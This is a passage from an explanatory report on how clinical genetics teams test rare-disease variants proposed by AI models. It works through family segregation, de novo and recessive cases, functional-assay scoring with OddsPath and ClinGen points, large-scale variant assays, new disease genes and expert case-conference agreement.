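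She gets no points for phenotype because seizures have too many possible causes. Biesecker and colleagues list seizures among the features for which the phenotype criterion is inappropriate. ACGS also rules out using a seizure disorder alone unless it has a specific EEG pattern. *Phenotypic compatibility and specificity in genomic variant classification* cites a study in which nine laboratories applied this criterion less consistently than any other.

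Testing relatives can also strengthen the case for one candidate variant by ruling out another. Tuberous sclerosis, which causes growths in many organs, comes from variants in TSC2 in about 69% of patients and in TSC1 in about 26%. Biesecker and colleagues imagine a family with three affected members and a candidate variant in each gene. At first the TSC2 variant looks more likely, with 4 points to the TSC1 variant's 1.5. But results from two of the relatives show that the TSC2 variant does not follow the disease, while the TSC1 variant does. With the TSC2 variant excluded, the TSC1 variant rises to the 5-point limit. This is useful when an AI model has proposed several candidates, because the team can test the same relatives for all of them.

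### Variants that neither parent has

Many severe childhood diseases come from de novo variants, and the family may have no other carriers. Suppose the girl's parents and siblings are all healthy, and neither parent has the variant.

The laboratory first has to confirm that the people tested are her biological parents. If they are not, an inherited variant can look new. ClinGen warns that confirming the father alone is not enough, because egg donation, surrogacy or a mistake in embryo transfer can mean that the woman tested is not the biological mother. Sequencing the whole trio normally confirms both parents, since a child shares half of her DNA with each. Under the RS1 rules, a de novo variant in one patient with the typical eye disease is strong evidence if the laboratory has confirmed the biological mother's identity, but only moderate evidence if the laboratory has assumed it.

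New variants are common in healthy children too. *Primary complex motor stereotypies are associated with de novo damaging DNA coding mutations* estimated that the 750 unaffected children in its comparison group had an average of 1.18 new variants each in the protein-coding parts of their genes. An average of 0.77 of these were missense variants, like the girl's. If these missense variants occur at random, about 54% of unaffected children have at least one.

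Affected and unaffected children can have nearly the same average number of new variants. In *Genomic analysis of 116 autism families strengthens known risk genes*, children with autism had an average of 1.24 new coding variants, and their unaffected siblings had 1.18. Some new variants do contribute to autism, but on those averages about 95% of the ones in the autistic children would have occurred anyway.

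How much a de novo variant proves depends on how many genes could have explained the illness. If all of the roughly 20,000 human genes were the same size, the chance that a healthy child has a new coding variant in one gene named in advance would be about 1 in 17,000. But if 1,500 genes could plausibly explain seizures and delayed speech, about 9% of healthy children would have a new coding variant in one of them. A model that searches all 1,500 can easily find a harmless de novo variant.

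For this reason, ClinGen's scoring gives less credit when the phenotype is less specific to the gene. If the girl's variant is confirmed as de novo, it would probably earn only 1 point, bringing its total to 4 and leaving it classified as uncertain. It would earn more in a patient with a rare combination of features that points to one gene.

Mosaicism can also make an inherited variant look new. A parent may have the variant in only some cells, including some eggs or sperm, and a blood test can miss it. Because the variant still arose recently, this matters less for judging whether it is harmful than for the parents' next pregnancy. If many of the father's sperm carry the variant, another child could easily inherit it. A blood test can also detect the variant in a mosaic parent who is healthy because too few cells elsewhere carry it. Someone who mistakes that parent for an ordinary healthy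 carrier may wrongly reject the variant as the cause of the child's disease.

### Two variants in a recessive disease

A patient may have two different damaging variants in a gene for a recessive disease, but if both are on the copy from the mother, the copy from the father still works. Laboratories therefore check the phase of the variants, meaning whether they are on the same copy or different ones.

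Testing the parents usually shows whether the two variants are on the same copy of the gene or on different copies. If one variant comes from each parent, the variants are on different copies. If the mother has both and the father has neither, the variants are almost certainly on the same copy, and the pair does not explain a recessive disease. When the parents are unavailable, the patient's children can help, because each child inherits only one of the patient's two copies, apart from rare exchanges between them. Long-read sequencing can also show whether the variants are on the same copy if a single read covers both. This is particularly useful when one variant is de novo, because the parents' results do not show which copy it is on.

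Siblings provide further evidence once the phase is known. An affected sibling has a 1/4 chance of inheriting the same two copies, so finding both variants in that sibling gives a ratio of 4, or 2 points for each variant. A healthy sibling has a 3/4 chance of not inheriting both, which gives a ratio of 4/3. Under the ClinGen guidance, that is worth 0.4 points, so five healthy siblings provide as much evidence as one affected sibling.

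If an affected sibling does not carry both variants, and both siblings have the same disease, at least one of the variants must be harmless. Family testing cannot show which one, so Biesecker and colleagues recommend counting little or nothing against either.

### When a family misleads

A harmless variant can follow a disease perfectly because it is close to the real cause. Parents pass on DNA in long stretches, so neighbouring variants usually stay together. For example, researchers thought a CFTR variant called p.Ile148Thr caused cystic fibrosis, but the actual cause was a six-letter deletion elsewhere on the same copy of the gene. Testing more relatives would have exposed the mistake only if one of them had inherited one variant without the other. Testing apparently unrelated families may not help either, if they inherited the same stretch of DNA from a distant ancestor.

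The laboratory can at least divide the evidence between two neighbouring variants, but only if it has detected both. Biesecker and colleagues describe a cystinosis patient with two missense variants on the CTNS copy from his father. That copy has about a 96% chance of being pathogenic, so each variant gets 48%, which is worth 2.5 points.

The formula 2^m assumes full penetrance, meaning that everyone with the variant gets the disease. If 20% of carriers stay healthy instead, the girl's healthy sister, who does not have the variant, contributes a factor of 1.67 rather than 2, and the family's ratio falls from 8 to 6.7.

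The difference would be much greater if the sister did carry the variant. With full penetrance, her good health would rule out the variant as the cause. With 80% penetrance, it would only divide the odds by 3, leaving a ratio of 1.3 for the whole family. A team that wrongly assumed full penetrance would reject a variant that might well be the cause. To avoid this, Biesecker and colleagues advise counting only affected relatives when penetrance is reduced. In the original family, that would remove the sister's point, and the girl's variant would drop from 6 points back to 5, which is classed as uncertain.

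A relative can also have the same disease from a different cause, which geneticists call a phenocopy. FutureLearn gives the example of a woman with a BRCA1 variant whose sister has breast cancer but not the variant. The sister's cancer may have arisen by chance, so it doesn't show that the variant is harmless. Phenocopies are a particular problem in common diseases. *Rare variants in NEUROD1 and PDX1 are low penetrance causes of MODY* re-examined published families with a supposedly inherited form of diabetes and concluded that two of the proposed genes, APPL1 and WFS1, were not associated with it.

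*shinyseg*, which presents a web tool for these calculations, notes that counting transmissions works well with full penetrance and no phenocopies but is less useful otherwise. More complete methods calculate the probability of the whole pedigree from each relative's age, illness and genetic result. They need good estimates of how often carriers and non-carriers fall ill, which are often unavailable for rare diseases.

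Most families are also small. *Dealing With BRCA1/2 Unclassified Variants in a Cancer Genetics Clinic* tested 13 uncertain variants in 11 Italian families, and segregation excluded seven of the variants. But two that did follow the disease had only one informative transmission each, with ratios just below 2. A small family can therefore cast serious doubt on a variant but may provide very little support for one.

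*Cosegregation analysis following an excellent response to olaparib in a pancreatic cancer patient* included 71 blood relatives in its analysis of one BRCA2 variant. The LOD score was 9.85, or odds of about 7 billion to 1 in favor of linkage between the variant and the disease. Few clinics can recruit that many relatives. *A simple method for co-segregation analysis* suggests looking for distant relatives with extreme histories, such as a very early cancer or good health in old age, because they are the most informative.

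Chance matches are a particular risk in small families when an AI model has proposed several candidates. Suppose it proposed six dominant variants for the girl, all harmless and on different chromosomes. Each has a 1/8 chance of matching the pattern of disease in her father, brother and sister by luck, so the chance that at least one matches is 55%. If the team tested all six and reported only the match, the result would look like confirmation even though it was a coincidence.

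### Relatives whose data the model has not seen

Testing the girl's relatives is useful because the model did not have their DNA. Her notes may have mentioned that her father and brother had seizures, but the model had no data on who carried the variant. A harmless variant had only a 1/8 chance of following the disease in this family, however well the model had matched it to her symptoms. The reviewers can use this result without following the model's reasoning.

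Trio data that the model has already used do not provide the same protection. Most of the packets in the Boston study included data from both parents, so the model could look for de novo variants or for pairs of variants with one inherited from each parent. If it proposed a variant because of such a pattern, testing the parents again can catch a sequencing error or a sample mix-up, but it mainly confirms that the variant is there and where it came from. It adds no new evidence that the variant causes the disease. The laboratory can count the de novo status once, if the starting probability does not already reflect it.

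New evidence from a small family may also be too weak to overcome a low starting probability. In Boston, perhaps 1 to 3% of the model's candidates became part of a diagnosis. If the girl's variant starts at 2%, with its rarity, prediction score and fit with her symptoms already taken into account, the ratio of 8 from her family's three informative transmissions raises the probability to only 14%. Her family would need nine such transmissions to pass 90%.

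Even nine transmissions would not show whether the girl's missense variant or an undetected change beside it causes the disease. To find out, a laboratory has to test what the variant itself does.

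## Testing a variant or a new disease gene in the laboratory

Before a laboratory studies what the girl's variant does, it confirms that she has it. Most sequencing machines read DNA in short fragments, and software works out where in the genome each fragment belongs. Some genes have a near-identical copy elsewhere. If the software assigns a fragment of the copy to the gene, it can report a variant that the patient does not have. Repeating the same method would probably repeat the error, so laboratories prefer a different method, usually Sanger sequencing for a single-letter change. Testing a new blood sample also guards against swapped tubes.

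An inherited variant can also look de novo if sequencing misses it in a parent. If the girl's father has the variant on one of his two copies of the gene, each fragment sequenced from him has a 1/2 chance of coming from the other copy. With only four fragments covering the position, there is a 1 in 16 chance that none shows the variant. With 30 fragments, the chance is about one in a billion.

Larger or more complicated changes may need long-read sequencing. *Long-read genome sequencing and variant reanalysis increase diagnostic yield in neurodevelopmental disorders* (2024) describes 96 patients whose short-read results had given no answer. The team found something new and possibly relevant in 16 of them. In nine of the 16, short reads had already detected the variant correctly, and only its interpretation had changed, mostly because new links between genes and diseases had been published.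 The other seven (7.3%, interval 3.6% to 14.3%) needed the long reads. Their variants included an inversion (a stretch of DNA turned back to front), two repeat expansions and a single-letter deletion.

In retrospect, the old short-read data contained signs of all seven variants, but the software had missed them, got their size or structure wrong, or filtered them out. An AI model that receives only the filtered table has little chance of proposing such a variant. The 22q11.2 deletion in Boston was an exception because some poor-quality entries had stayed in the table.

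### What each kind of test measures

To make a protein, a cell first copies the gene into RNA. It then splices the RNA, cutting out the stretches that do not code for protein (introns) and joining the remaining pieces (exons). A variant that disrupts splicing can remove an exon or leave part of an intron in place, and RNA sequencing can show either change directly.

*RareCollab* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient with two variants in the NBAS gene. One obviously cuts the protein short. The other is 403 letters inside an intron, where most filters would discard it, but the patient's RNA suggested that cells were skipping an exon. RareCollab, which uses a language model to combine RNA with other evidence, ranked the two variants first and second. Among 119 patients with known diagnoses, RNA evidence helped it find or rank the right variant in 42 (35%) when it could not use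 databases of earlier classifications. For 16 of those patients, it would not have proposed the variant from DNA alone.

RareCollab uses RNA to choose its candidates, so a laboratory should not treat the same RNA data as an independent check on that choice. The laboratory also has to avoid scoring the RNA finding twice. In the UK, Durkie and colleagues put RNA results under the criterion for variants that disable a gene and reserve the functional criterion for tests of the protein.

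Enzyme tests show how well an enzyme works in the patient overall, rather than the effect of a single variant. A laboratory can measure the enzyme's activity in blood or tissue, or measure the substances that build up when activity is too low. Low activity of the enzyme alpha-galactosidase, for instance, points to Fabry disease. But if a boy has two rare variants in his only copy of the enzyme's gene, low activity does not show which one is responsible. Durkie and colleagues therefore score these tests as evidence about the patient's phenotype.

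Methylation tests have a similar limit. They measure chemical tags on DNA that help control which genes are active. Some developmental disorders, such as Kabuki syndrome, leave a recognisable pattern of these tags in blood. A matching pattern helps when a patient has an uncertain variant in a gene linked to that disorder, but it is more direct evidence for the disorder than for the variant. Many genes have no known pattern.

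Researchers can study a protein in close to its natural setting by using cells grown from a patient's skin or blood. These cells also contain all of the patient's other variants. To test the effect of one variant, researchers can correct it by gene editing and see whether the problem goes away, or put it into healthy cells and see whether the problem appears. Editing can accidentally change other parts of the genome, so they have to check for that too.

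Flies, fish and mice can show how a genetic change affects a whole body. In most experiments, researchers disable the gene entirely, which reveals what the gene does but not whether a particular patient's variant harms it. Brnich, Abou Tayoun and colleagues (2019), in *Recommendations for application of the functional evidence PS3/BS3 criterion*, add that an animal may lack a counterpart of the human gene, and that results can differ between strains of the same species. Using several strains would help but costs more.

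### Deciding how much a test counts

Under the 2015 framework, a "well-established" functional test counted as strong evidence by default, which is 4 points. Laboratories disagreed about which tests qualified. Brnich and colleagues, writing for ClinGen, recommend starting from no evidence at all and working through four steps:

1. Define how the gene causes the disease. Its protein may do too little, do something new, or interfere with the normal protein from the other copy.
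2. Decide which kinds of test reflect that mechanism.
3. Examine the particular experiment, including its controls and whether the researchers repeated it.
4. Apply the result to the patient's variant.

The third step depends mainly on control variants, which other evidence has already shown to be pathogenic or benign. The formula is:

OddsPath = [P2 × (1 − P1)] / [(1 − P2) × P1]

P1 is the share of pathogenic variants among all the controls. P2 is their share among the controls that gave the same result as the patient's variant. OddsPath is the factor by which that result multiplies the odds that the patient's variant is pathogenic.

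Suppose the girl's gene makes an ion channel, a pore that carries electrical current into nerve cells, and that the known disease-causing variants weaken the current. A laboratory puts each control variant into cells and measures the current. All six pathogenic controls weaken it, and all five benign controls leave it normal.

P1 is 6/11. On the raw results P2 would be 6/6, and the formula would divide by zero, as if the test could never be wrong. Eleven controls cannot justify that much confidence. Brnich and colleagues therefore add one imaginary misread variant to the group, in case the next real one would have been misread. With an imaginary benign variant among the abnormal results, P2 becomes 6/7 (P1 stays the same), and:

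OddsPath = (6/7 × 5/11) / (1/7 × 6/11) = 5

That is moderate evidence, worth 2 points:

| OddsPath | Points |
|---|---|
| Below 0.053 | −4 |
| 0.053 to 0.23 | −2 |
| 0.23 to 0.48 | −1 |
| 0.48 to 2.1 | 0 |
| 2.1 to 4.3 | +1 |
| 4.3 to 18.7 | +2 |
| 18.7 to 350 | +4 |
| Above 350 | +8 |

If a test classifies every control correctly, the odds for an abnormal result equal the number of benign controls. *Refinement of the assignment to the ACMG/AMP BS3 and PS3 criteria* gives two examples from BRCA1. One test had 11 pathogenic and five benign controls, and the other had five of each, but both reached odds of 5. The six extra pathogenic controls did not strengthen the evidence from an abnormal result, because the main worry about such a result is a false alarm, and only benign controls can show how often false alarms happen. In *Precision screening facilitates clinical classification of BRCA2-PALB2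 binding variants*, nine benign controls gave odds of 9, which is worth only 2 points, and strong evidence would have required 19 benign controls.

The number of pathogenic controls matters when the patient's variant gives a normal result, because the odds are then 1 divided by that number. A normal current in the girl's test would give odds of 1/6, or about 0.17, and take 2 points off her variant's score.

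One real mistake makes a large difference in a test this small. If one of the five benign controls had weakened the current, the abnormal group would contain two misread variants, counting the imaginary one, and the odds would fall to 2.5, worth 1 point.

When nobody has calculated the odds, Brnich and colleagues allow 1 point for a test with good experimental controls but no more than 10 control variants, and 2 points for one with at least 11. They ask for a mix of pathogenic and benign variants because, under the formula, ten pathogenic controls and one benign one would give odds of 1, which is no evidence.

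### The girl's final score

The girl's variant cuts the current to 20% of normal, as low as in the pathogenic controls. This table adds the result to the evidence from the earlier checks, using the ClinGen guidance for her family. The last column starts from 2%, roughly the share of the Boston model's candidates that became part of a diagnosis, and assumes the model had already used the variant's rarity and prediction score to choose it.

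| Evidence added | Points | Total | Probability on the standard scale | Probability from a 2% start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarity | 1 | 1 | 19% | 2% |
| AlphaMissense score | 2 | 3 | 50% | 2% |
| Father, brother and sister | 3 | 6 | 90% | 14% |
| Current in cells | 2 | 8 | 97.5% | 45% |

With 8 points, the variant is likely pathogenic. The test also settles the disagreement between laboratories, because it raises the variant's score under UK rules from 4 points after the family tests to 6. The UK score would also have risen from 4 to 6 in the de novo version of the case.

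In the last column, which starts from 2%, the variant is still slightly more likely to be harmless than harmful after two successful checks. To raise the probability that it is harmful to 90%, the cell test would need odds of about 55, which means classifying about 55 benign controls without a mistake. Since 2% is probably too low for a model's first choice, the right answer for such a candidate may well lie between the two columns.

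The current is new evidence, like the relatives' DNA, because nobody had measured it when the model chose the variant. If the model had found a published experiment on this variant, the laboratory could still count that experiment once as evidence, but not as an independent test of the model's choice.

### How a sound experiment can mislead

Even a perfectly run experiment can lead to the wrong conclusion if it uses the wrong type of cell. Blood is easy to collect, and 115 of the 119 patients in the RareCollab test had RNA from blood. But a gene that works mainly in the brain may be barely active in blood, and cells in different tissues can splice the same gene differently, so normal RNA in blood does not rule out abnormal RNA in a nerve cell.

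The test may also measure the wrong function. Tejura, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A scalable approach to resolving variants of uncertain significance*, tested 1,407 variants for changes in the amount of protein, its location in the cell or the other proteins it binds to, though not every variant went through every test. Of the known pathogenic variants, 32% gave an abnormal result, compared with 9% of the benign ones. These rates mean that an abnormal result multiplies the odds that a variant is pathogenic by about 3.6, worth 1 point, while a normal result multiplies them by 0.75, too small a change to count. In 40% of the 30 genes that went through all three tests, pathogenic variants showed an effect in only one test, and in a third of the genes they showed no effect in any test.

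A normal result usually proves less than an abnormal one, because losing one essential function is enough to cause disease, while a variant is harmless only if it leaves every relevant function intact. A cell test of the girl's channel might measure the current correctly but fail to show that the protein never reaches the right part of a nerve cell.

Many experiments also make cells produce far more protein than usual. If a variant leaves each protein molecule with 20% of its normal activity but the cells make 10 times the normal amount, total activity will be twice normal and the variant will look harmless. Testing known pathogenic variants as controls can expose this problem, because they would look harmless too.

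Another shortcut is to use a copy of the gene without introns. The copy needs no splicing, so the experiment cannot show whether the variant disrupts that step. A missense variant that disrupts splicing may therefore produce a working protein in the test but hardly any in the patient. Laboratories can test splicing separately by putting a small piece of the gene, with its introns, into cells. *Evidence-based recommendations for application of construct-based splicing data in clinical variant classification* warns, however, that a piece with only one exon cannot reveal a change that affects several exons.

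The opposite mistake is to find real damage and assume it causes disease. One BRCA2 variant removes the last 93 amino acids of the protein, but Durkie and colleagues note that it does not confer a high or moderate risk of familial breast cancer. A BRCA1 variant destroys a normal splicing site but is benign, because cells naturally make another version of the RNA that still works. Brnich and colleagues want laboratories to call such results "functionally abnormal" and keep "pathogenic" for the final classification.

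Partial damage is harder to judge. *Automated patch clamp data improve variant classification and penetrance stratification* measured currents through a heart channel called SCN5A. It gives 4 points for the most severe losses, and 2 or 1 for milder ones. This scale seems fairer than a single cut-off, but it still needs evidence that people with the milder losses fall ill.

### Testing thousands of variants at once

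Most rare variants will never be tested individually. Tejura and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of missense variants in disease genes are still uncertain. Their solution is to test nearly every possible variant in a gene together, before most patients with those variants come to a clinic.

Researchers have used two main methods. In one, they attach a fluorescent label to the protein, give each cell one variant, sort the cells by brightness and sequence each group. Dim cells have little protein, often because the variant makes it unstable. In the other, called saturation genome editing, they write each single-letter change into the DNA of cells that have one copy of the genome and cannot grow without the gene. Variants that disable the gene gradually disappear from the dish. Because the change is in the cell's own DNA, this method can also detect splicing damage.

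The team covered 62,215 variants in 10 genes, including CTCF, which causes the disorder that DeepRare mistook for Cornelia de Lange syndrome. They then added published experiments on 30 more genes.

OddsPath gives a variant just past the cut-off as many points as one far beyond it. Tejura and colleagues developed an alternative, ExCALIBR, which assigns points to each score separately, based on how known pathogenic and benign variants are spread across the range of scores. The results agreed with ClinVar for 97.9% of known variants, compared with 93.6% using the original cut-offs. The improvement came partly from leaving more difficult cases undecided, as the share of uncertain variants with scores in the indeterminate range rose from 6.8% to 20.3%.

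Next, the team combined the experimental results with scores from REVEL, a prediction program, and ignored all other evidence. This reclassified 12,135 of 16,115 uncertain variants (75%). Of these, 11,184 became benign or likely benign, and 951 became pathogenic or likely pathogenic. No variant became pathogenic on prediction alone. The method would therefore mainly help a team checking AI candidates to reject many of them quickly.

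Among 10,228 variants that ClinVar already listed as pathogenic or benign, the method left about 30% uncertain and reached the opposite conclusion for 67. If ClinVar was right, the method was wrong on 0.66% of all the variants, or 0.9% of the 7,152 it classified. The error rate was higher, at 2.2%, in a check against 194 variants whose classifications did not depend on experiments or predictions, though that is only about four variants.

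More important, the method called a pathogenic variant benign in 62 of the 67 disagreements. A clinic that relied on it would rarely give a family a false diagnosis but could occasionally reject a correct one. The risk is greatest at −1 point, which is enough to classify a variant as likely benign on the points scale. Tejura and colleagues estimate that an experiment or program providing such weak evidence would miss about 40% of pathogenic variants, and they advise caution when it is the only evidence. Current UK rules avoid this by requiring at least two criteria.

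The choice of controls can also make a large-scale test look better than it is. Many researchers check their test on variants that cut the protein short and silent changes that leave it the same, which are easy to tell apart. In *‘Truthsets’ for clinical validation of large-scale functional assays*, Allen, Rowlands and colleagues (2026) recommend using only missense controls when laboratories will apply the test mainly to missense variants, as in the girl's case. They based their advice on 2,120 ways of choosing controls for published tests.

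Benign missense controls are scarce because laboratories have little reason to report harmless variants. Allen and colleagues suggest adding variants that are too common to cause the disease and that prediction programs also rate as harmless. In one of their examples, 89 of 2,147 benign controls tested as damaging. Adding the imaginary extra variant makes 90 false alarms in 2,147, so the odds are about 24, or just over 4 points. With a large set of controls, a test can therefore provide strong evidence even if it makes some mistakes.

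They also warn about circularity, which is a risk for laboratory tests as well as for prediction programs. Ideally, researchers would use only control variants that were classified before the test was published and without functional evidence, but this can leave too few controls.

Few clinical laboratories will repeat all this work. *Validating data from Multiplex Assays of Variant Effect* surveyed clinical scientists in the UK's National Health Service. Most said they would be unlikely to change the points that a trusted central body had given a test, but some still wanted a guarantee that the test covered every way the gene can cause disease.

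This trust will matter more under the forthcoming classification standard. According to Allen and colleagues, functional evidence will be worth from −8 to +8 points, so one experiment could make a variant likely pathogenic on its own. Brnich and colleagues had required at least one other kind of evidence for a pathogenic classification, however strong the test. Allen and colleagues are particularly concerned about healthy people who learn from screening that they have a variant classified as likely pathogenic from one experiment alone.

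Public functional scores for thousands of variants also change what a functional test can show about an AI model. Tejura and colleagues put their scores in an online database and provisionally classified 56,341 variants that nobody had yet reported in a person. A model with access to those scores can use them to choose its candidate. The experiment is still good evidence about the variant, but looking up the same score afterwards would add no new evidence.

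### A gene with no known link to the disease

Everything so far assumes that damage to the gene is known to cause the disease. If an AI model proposes a new disease gene, that link needs evidence of its own. A functional test is also much harder to validate, because OddsPath requires pathogenic controls and a new disease gene has none.

ClinGen's expert panels grade the link between a gene and a disease on a scale that Strande and colleagues published in 2017. They can give up to 12 points for genetic evidence from patients and up to 6 for experiments:

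| Level | Points |
|---|---|
| Limited | Up to 6 |
| Moderate | 7 to 11 |
| Strong | 12 to 18 |
| Definitive | 12 to 18, and the finding has held up over time |

These points are separate from the ones for variants. Panels can also mark a link as disputed or refuted. Experiments alone, however many, cannot raise a gene's rating above limited, so even convincing results in mice cannot replace evidence from more patients. Durkie and colleagues allow points for a variant that disables a gene only if the gene's link to the disease is rated at least moderate. When they wrote, ClinGen had rated more than 1,750 genes moderate or higher. Laboratories have to judge the evidence for the rest themselves.

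Teams look for more patients through Matchmaker Exchange, a network that connects databases of unsolved cases around the world. A clinician enters a candidate gene and the patient's features in one database, such as GeneMatcher, and can learn whether someone elsewhere has entered the same gene. The clinicians then compare their patients directly.

Matches can arise by chance. The unaffected children in the study of movement disorders had an average of 1.18 new coding variants each, spread over about 20,000 genes. At that rate, a database of 30,000 patients would contain about two people with a new coding variant in any gene of average size, even if the gene had nothing to do with their disease. A match between two patients is convincing only if they share something unusual, such as a rare combination of features. Developmental delay alone would not be enough, since many patients in these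 databases have it.

An AI program's proposal about the BRSK1 gene gained support from additional patients and experiments in flies. *Diagnosis of patients with a rare disease using flies and AI*, published by EARA, a European association for animal research, describes a child with an undiagnosed developmental condition. The program, AI-MARRVEL, flagged a rare BRSK1 variant in the child that standard analysis had missed. After the researchers shared the result, they found more patients and eventually studied ten affected people from seven unrelated families. Flies without the equivalent gene had trouble moving and died early, and adding the normal human gene largely reversed these problems.

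The fly experiment is good evidence that the gene matters to nerve cells and that the human version can do the same job. It does not by itself show that each family's variant damages the gene. The patients' features, including delayed speech, autism and anxiety, were fairly common, so the case that the variants cause the condition depends heavily on their pattern in the seven families. EARA describes the variants as a possible cause.

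popEVE made proposals on a much larger scale. It is a model from Harvard Medical School that compares proteins across species and uses data on human populations to rank variants by how likely they are to cause severe disease. Researchers ran it on about 30,000 undiagnosed patients with severe developmental disorders. According to Broad Institute's *New AI model could speed rare disease diagnosis*, it picked out 123 genes that nobody had previously linked to such disorders, and other laboratories have since confirmed 25 of them. Spichak (2026), in *AI Models Could Improve Diagnosis and Care for Rare Diseases*, quotes a similar figure from the model's lead author, Rose Orenbuch, who said that other researchers had verified more than 25.

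That is about one gene in five, which is impressive for genes with no earlier link to these disorders. The other 98 or so may still be right, because researchers may not have found enough patients yet to confirm them. But the Broad Institute's article credits the model with identifying more than 100 alterations "responsible for" undiagnosed disease, a claim that 25 confirmations do not support. Neither account gives the ClinGen level of the confirmed genes. It is also unclear how many of them geneticists would have found without the model, since a simpler ranking method applied to the same patients might have found some of the same genes.

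The S1PR1 hypothesis has even less support because it rests on one patient, who has vitiligo, a heart defect in which the two main arteries are switched, and high blood pressure in the lungs. The Manton Center's team had examined the case several times without finding an answer. The variant deletes 11 amino acids from a cell-surface receptor. According to OpenAI, the model's hypothesis is that the deletion changes the receptor's signals in a way that reduces pigment production and helps immune cells stay in the skin.

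Brownstein told the OpenAI panel that the model had found a paper from about 2000 recommending S1PR1 as a serious candidate for vitiligo. She said people tire after about four pages of search results, while the model's search went to page 30. She then learned that the scientist who first cloned the gene worked in the next building, and the two groups are now studying it together.

A first experiment could compare the normal and shortened receptors in cells. If the shortened one signalled normally in the relevant cells, that would count strongly against the hypothesis. An abnormal signal would show that the deletion affects signalling, but not that it causes vitiligo, which is common enough that a patient could have both the disease and a rare variant by chance. The team would still need other patients with damaging S1PR1 variants, or relatives in whom the variant and the disease occur together.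 OpenAI's account also does not explain the heart defect or the lung condition.

### What the tests cost and how long they take

Beggs said sequencing a genome costs less than $1,000, a fraction of the cost of a typical MRI scan. He said a diagnosis is now possible within days or weeks, and that colleagues had once made one in 24 hours.

Functional tests have no comparable standard price. If a suitable test already exists, a laboratory may only have to send a sample, and if the gene has a public map, it can look up the variant's score in minutes. Otherwise, someone has to design the experiment, make the variants, find enough controls and repeat the measurements. Brnich and colleagues call this expensive and time-consuming, and suggest starting with genes that many patients have had tested or where the result would change treatment. The work with cells alone can take weeks. In one of the genome-editing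 experiments, on the gene RAD51D, researchers were still taking measurements on day 17.

Confirming a new disease gene can take much longer because nobody controls when another patient will turn up. The model in Boston needed minutes per case in 2025, but in late August 2026, Spichak reported that the hospital was still investigating whether the S1PR1 variant causes vitiligo.

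## Expert review and deference to the AI

With 8 points, the girl's variant is likely pathogenic. But her family wants to know whether it explains her illness. Clinical teams usually decide this at a case conference, where specialists go through one patient's evidence together.

### What the meeting decides

If published patients with the girl's epilepsy learned to speak at the usual age, the variant would explain her seizures but not her delayed speech. The seizures or her medication may have slowed her speech, the disease may vary more than the published cases suggest, or she may have a second disease. More points toward classifying the variant as harmful would not help the team choose among these explanations, because all three are compatible with a harmful variant.

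The Boston reviewers faced a similar question over Kyra's HSPB8 variant and a variant in another gene, CDK13. OpenAI says the imperfect fit in both may mean the diseases are broader than previously described, which more cases and laboratory work will have to test. That may well be right, but a team that can call any mismatch an unusual form of the disease can make almost any candidate fit. As a precaution, the team can list the features the candidate doesn't explain and search the patient's data again for a gene that would.

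If the disease fits the patient and the variant is pathogenic or likely pathogenic, the team reports it. If the fit is doubtful, the team can examine the patient again or order another test. It can also keep a reasonable hypothesis open until more evidence appears, as the Boston team did with S1PR1. If the disease clearly does not fit, the team rejects it as the explanation, although the variant keeps its classification and may still matter to relatives.

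### Looking again at the patient

A proposed diagnosis often predicts features that nobody has looked for, and going back to the patient to look for them is called reverse phenotyping. If the disease proposed for the girl tends to make children unsteady on their feet, the geneticist can watch her walk. The model had no record of her gait, so the result would be new evidence, like her relatives' DNA.

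Suppose that 80% of children with the disease are unsteady, compared with 10% of children who have similar seizures from other causes. Unsteadiness then multiplies the odds that she has the disease by 8, and a normal gait divides them by 4.5. But assessing gait takes judgement, and doctors may see unsteadiness because they expect it. If a doctor who knows the candidate diagnosis would call 30% of the unaffected children unsteady, the finding multiplies the odds by only 2.7.

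Looking for many features adds to the problem. If the disease predicts ten features, and each occurs independently in 10% of children without it, about 65% of those children will have at least one. A team that reports the one match and leaves out the nine misses will treat weak evidence as strong.

*CausalOdyssey* shows how large this kind of error can be. The system suggests one further feature to look for in each patient. An easy way to score it is to count a suggestion as correct whenever the reference database lists that feature for the patient's true disease, and 17.3% of suggestions passed that test. The system's designer also tried a harder one, hiding two recorded features from each of 503 patients, several times over, and checking whether the system asked for either. It did so 0.6% of the time, no better than picking a listed feature of the top-ranked disease at random. (Some patients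 may have had the suggested feature without anyone recording it, so the true rate could be higher.)

The two scores differ so much because patients often do not match the database. Only 37% of the features recorded for these patients appeared in the database's description of their disease. The absence of a textbook feature is therefore often a weak reason to reject a candidate, and the team should not assume that a feature is present because the disease predicts it. Looking again for the right feature is still worthwhile, since revealing one hidden feature would have put the correct disease first in another 11% of the tests.

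The geneticist can limit the effect of expectation by listing the features to look for before the examination, including some that would point to rival diseases, and recording which are absent. A colleague who does not know the candidate diagnosis can examine the patient. Blood tests and other measurements are also less open to the influence of expectation than judgements about gait or facial appearance.

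### How often experts agree

A case conference relies on experts' judgement, and experts often disagree about the same variant. *Performance of ACMG/AMP variant interpretation guidelines among nine laboratories* (Amendola, 2016) describes an early test of the ACMG/AMP framework on 99 variants. Nine of the variants went to every laboratory, and each of the others went to three. The laboratories fully agreed only 34% of the time, and using the new framework instead of their own methods made no significant difference. Discussion by email and then on conference calls raised agreement to 71%.

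Discussion can help by giving people facts they lacked, or it can simply persuade them. Harrison (2016), in *Clinical laboratories implement the ACMG/AMP guidelines to resolve differences in variant interpretations*, found that many disagreements arose because laboratories were working from different information. In a pilot, laboratories reassessed 115 variants on which they had differed and reached consensus on 82. Out-of-date classifications accounted for more than 40% of the differences, and sharing internal evidence, such as family data, resolved another 15%.

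A common points scale may reduce the remaining disagreement. In *Adaptation of ACMG-ClinGen Technical Standards for Copy Number Variant Interpretation Concordance* (2022), Zhang, Lin and colleagues gave nine Chinese laboratories 234 copy number variants (missing or extra stretches of DNA). All nine agreed on 18% of them using their previous methods and on 76% using a points scale. With the scale, they fully agreed on 65% of another 72 variants, which laboratories had submitted. Most variants in the 2016 test were of a different type, so these results don't show that a points scale would have improved agreement there.

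Public databases still often classify the same variant differently. *GDC*, a 2025 resource on inherited hearing loss, compared four databases and found 35,702 variants classified as pathogenic or likely pathogenic in at least one. For 7,851 of these (22%), another database had a medically different classification. But 11,607 of the variants appeared as pathogenic or likely pathogenic in only one source, with nothing to confirm or contradict them. Excluding those, about a third were in conflict. Because the databases may hold old entries, these figures don't directly measure how often today's laboratories disagree.

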